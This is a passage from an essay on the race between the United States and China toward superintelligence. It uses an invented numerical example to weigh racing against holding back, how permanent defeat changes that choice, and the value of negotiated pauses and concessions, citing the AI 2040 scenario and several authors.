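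Permanence also makes past recoveries a less reliable guide. If a defeated country's situation is worth 0.5 for 20 years and 0.95 for the next 80, it averages 0.86 over the century. If the winner could stop it from ever recovering, it would average 0.5. In the invented example, that drop alone changes the choice from holding back to racing. Much of what made defeat bearable in the past came later, as occupations ended and economies caught up. A permanent winner's first decisions about the loser would matter far more, whether kind or cruel.

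### When the choice is close

If racing and holding back have almost equal value, a country gains more from improving its options than from refining its estimate of v. In the invented example, with v at 0.665, cutting the risk of racing from 20 to 19 per cent adds 0.009 to the value of racing, which is 18 times the difference in value between the two options.

An agreement could add much more. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends but doesn't predict, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Alexander puts the chance of a well-designed pause at 15 per cent if the United States decided today to seek one and started negotiating with China. If such a pause were worth 0.95, and failed talks left both countries no worse off, trying would add about 0.035 to the value of either option.

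Failed talks could do harm, though, if one side used them to catch up. Alexander thinks China has a reason to agree because it is behind and gains from any delay, which is also why Americans might refuse. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the country that is behind could offer the leader concessions to make an agreement more attractive. The leader could also make promises about how it would treat the other side if the agreement failed and the leader won. Armstrong and colleagues similarly propose that countries reduce enmity by sharing discoveries and merging their projects. If these measures worked, they would make losing less bad, and neither side would have to guess how bad it would be from what happened to the Mexica or the Japanese.
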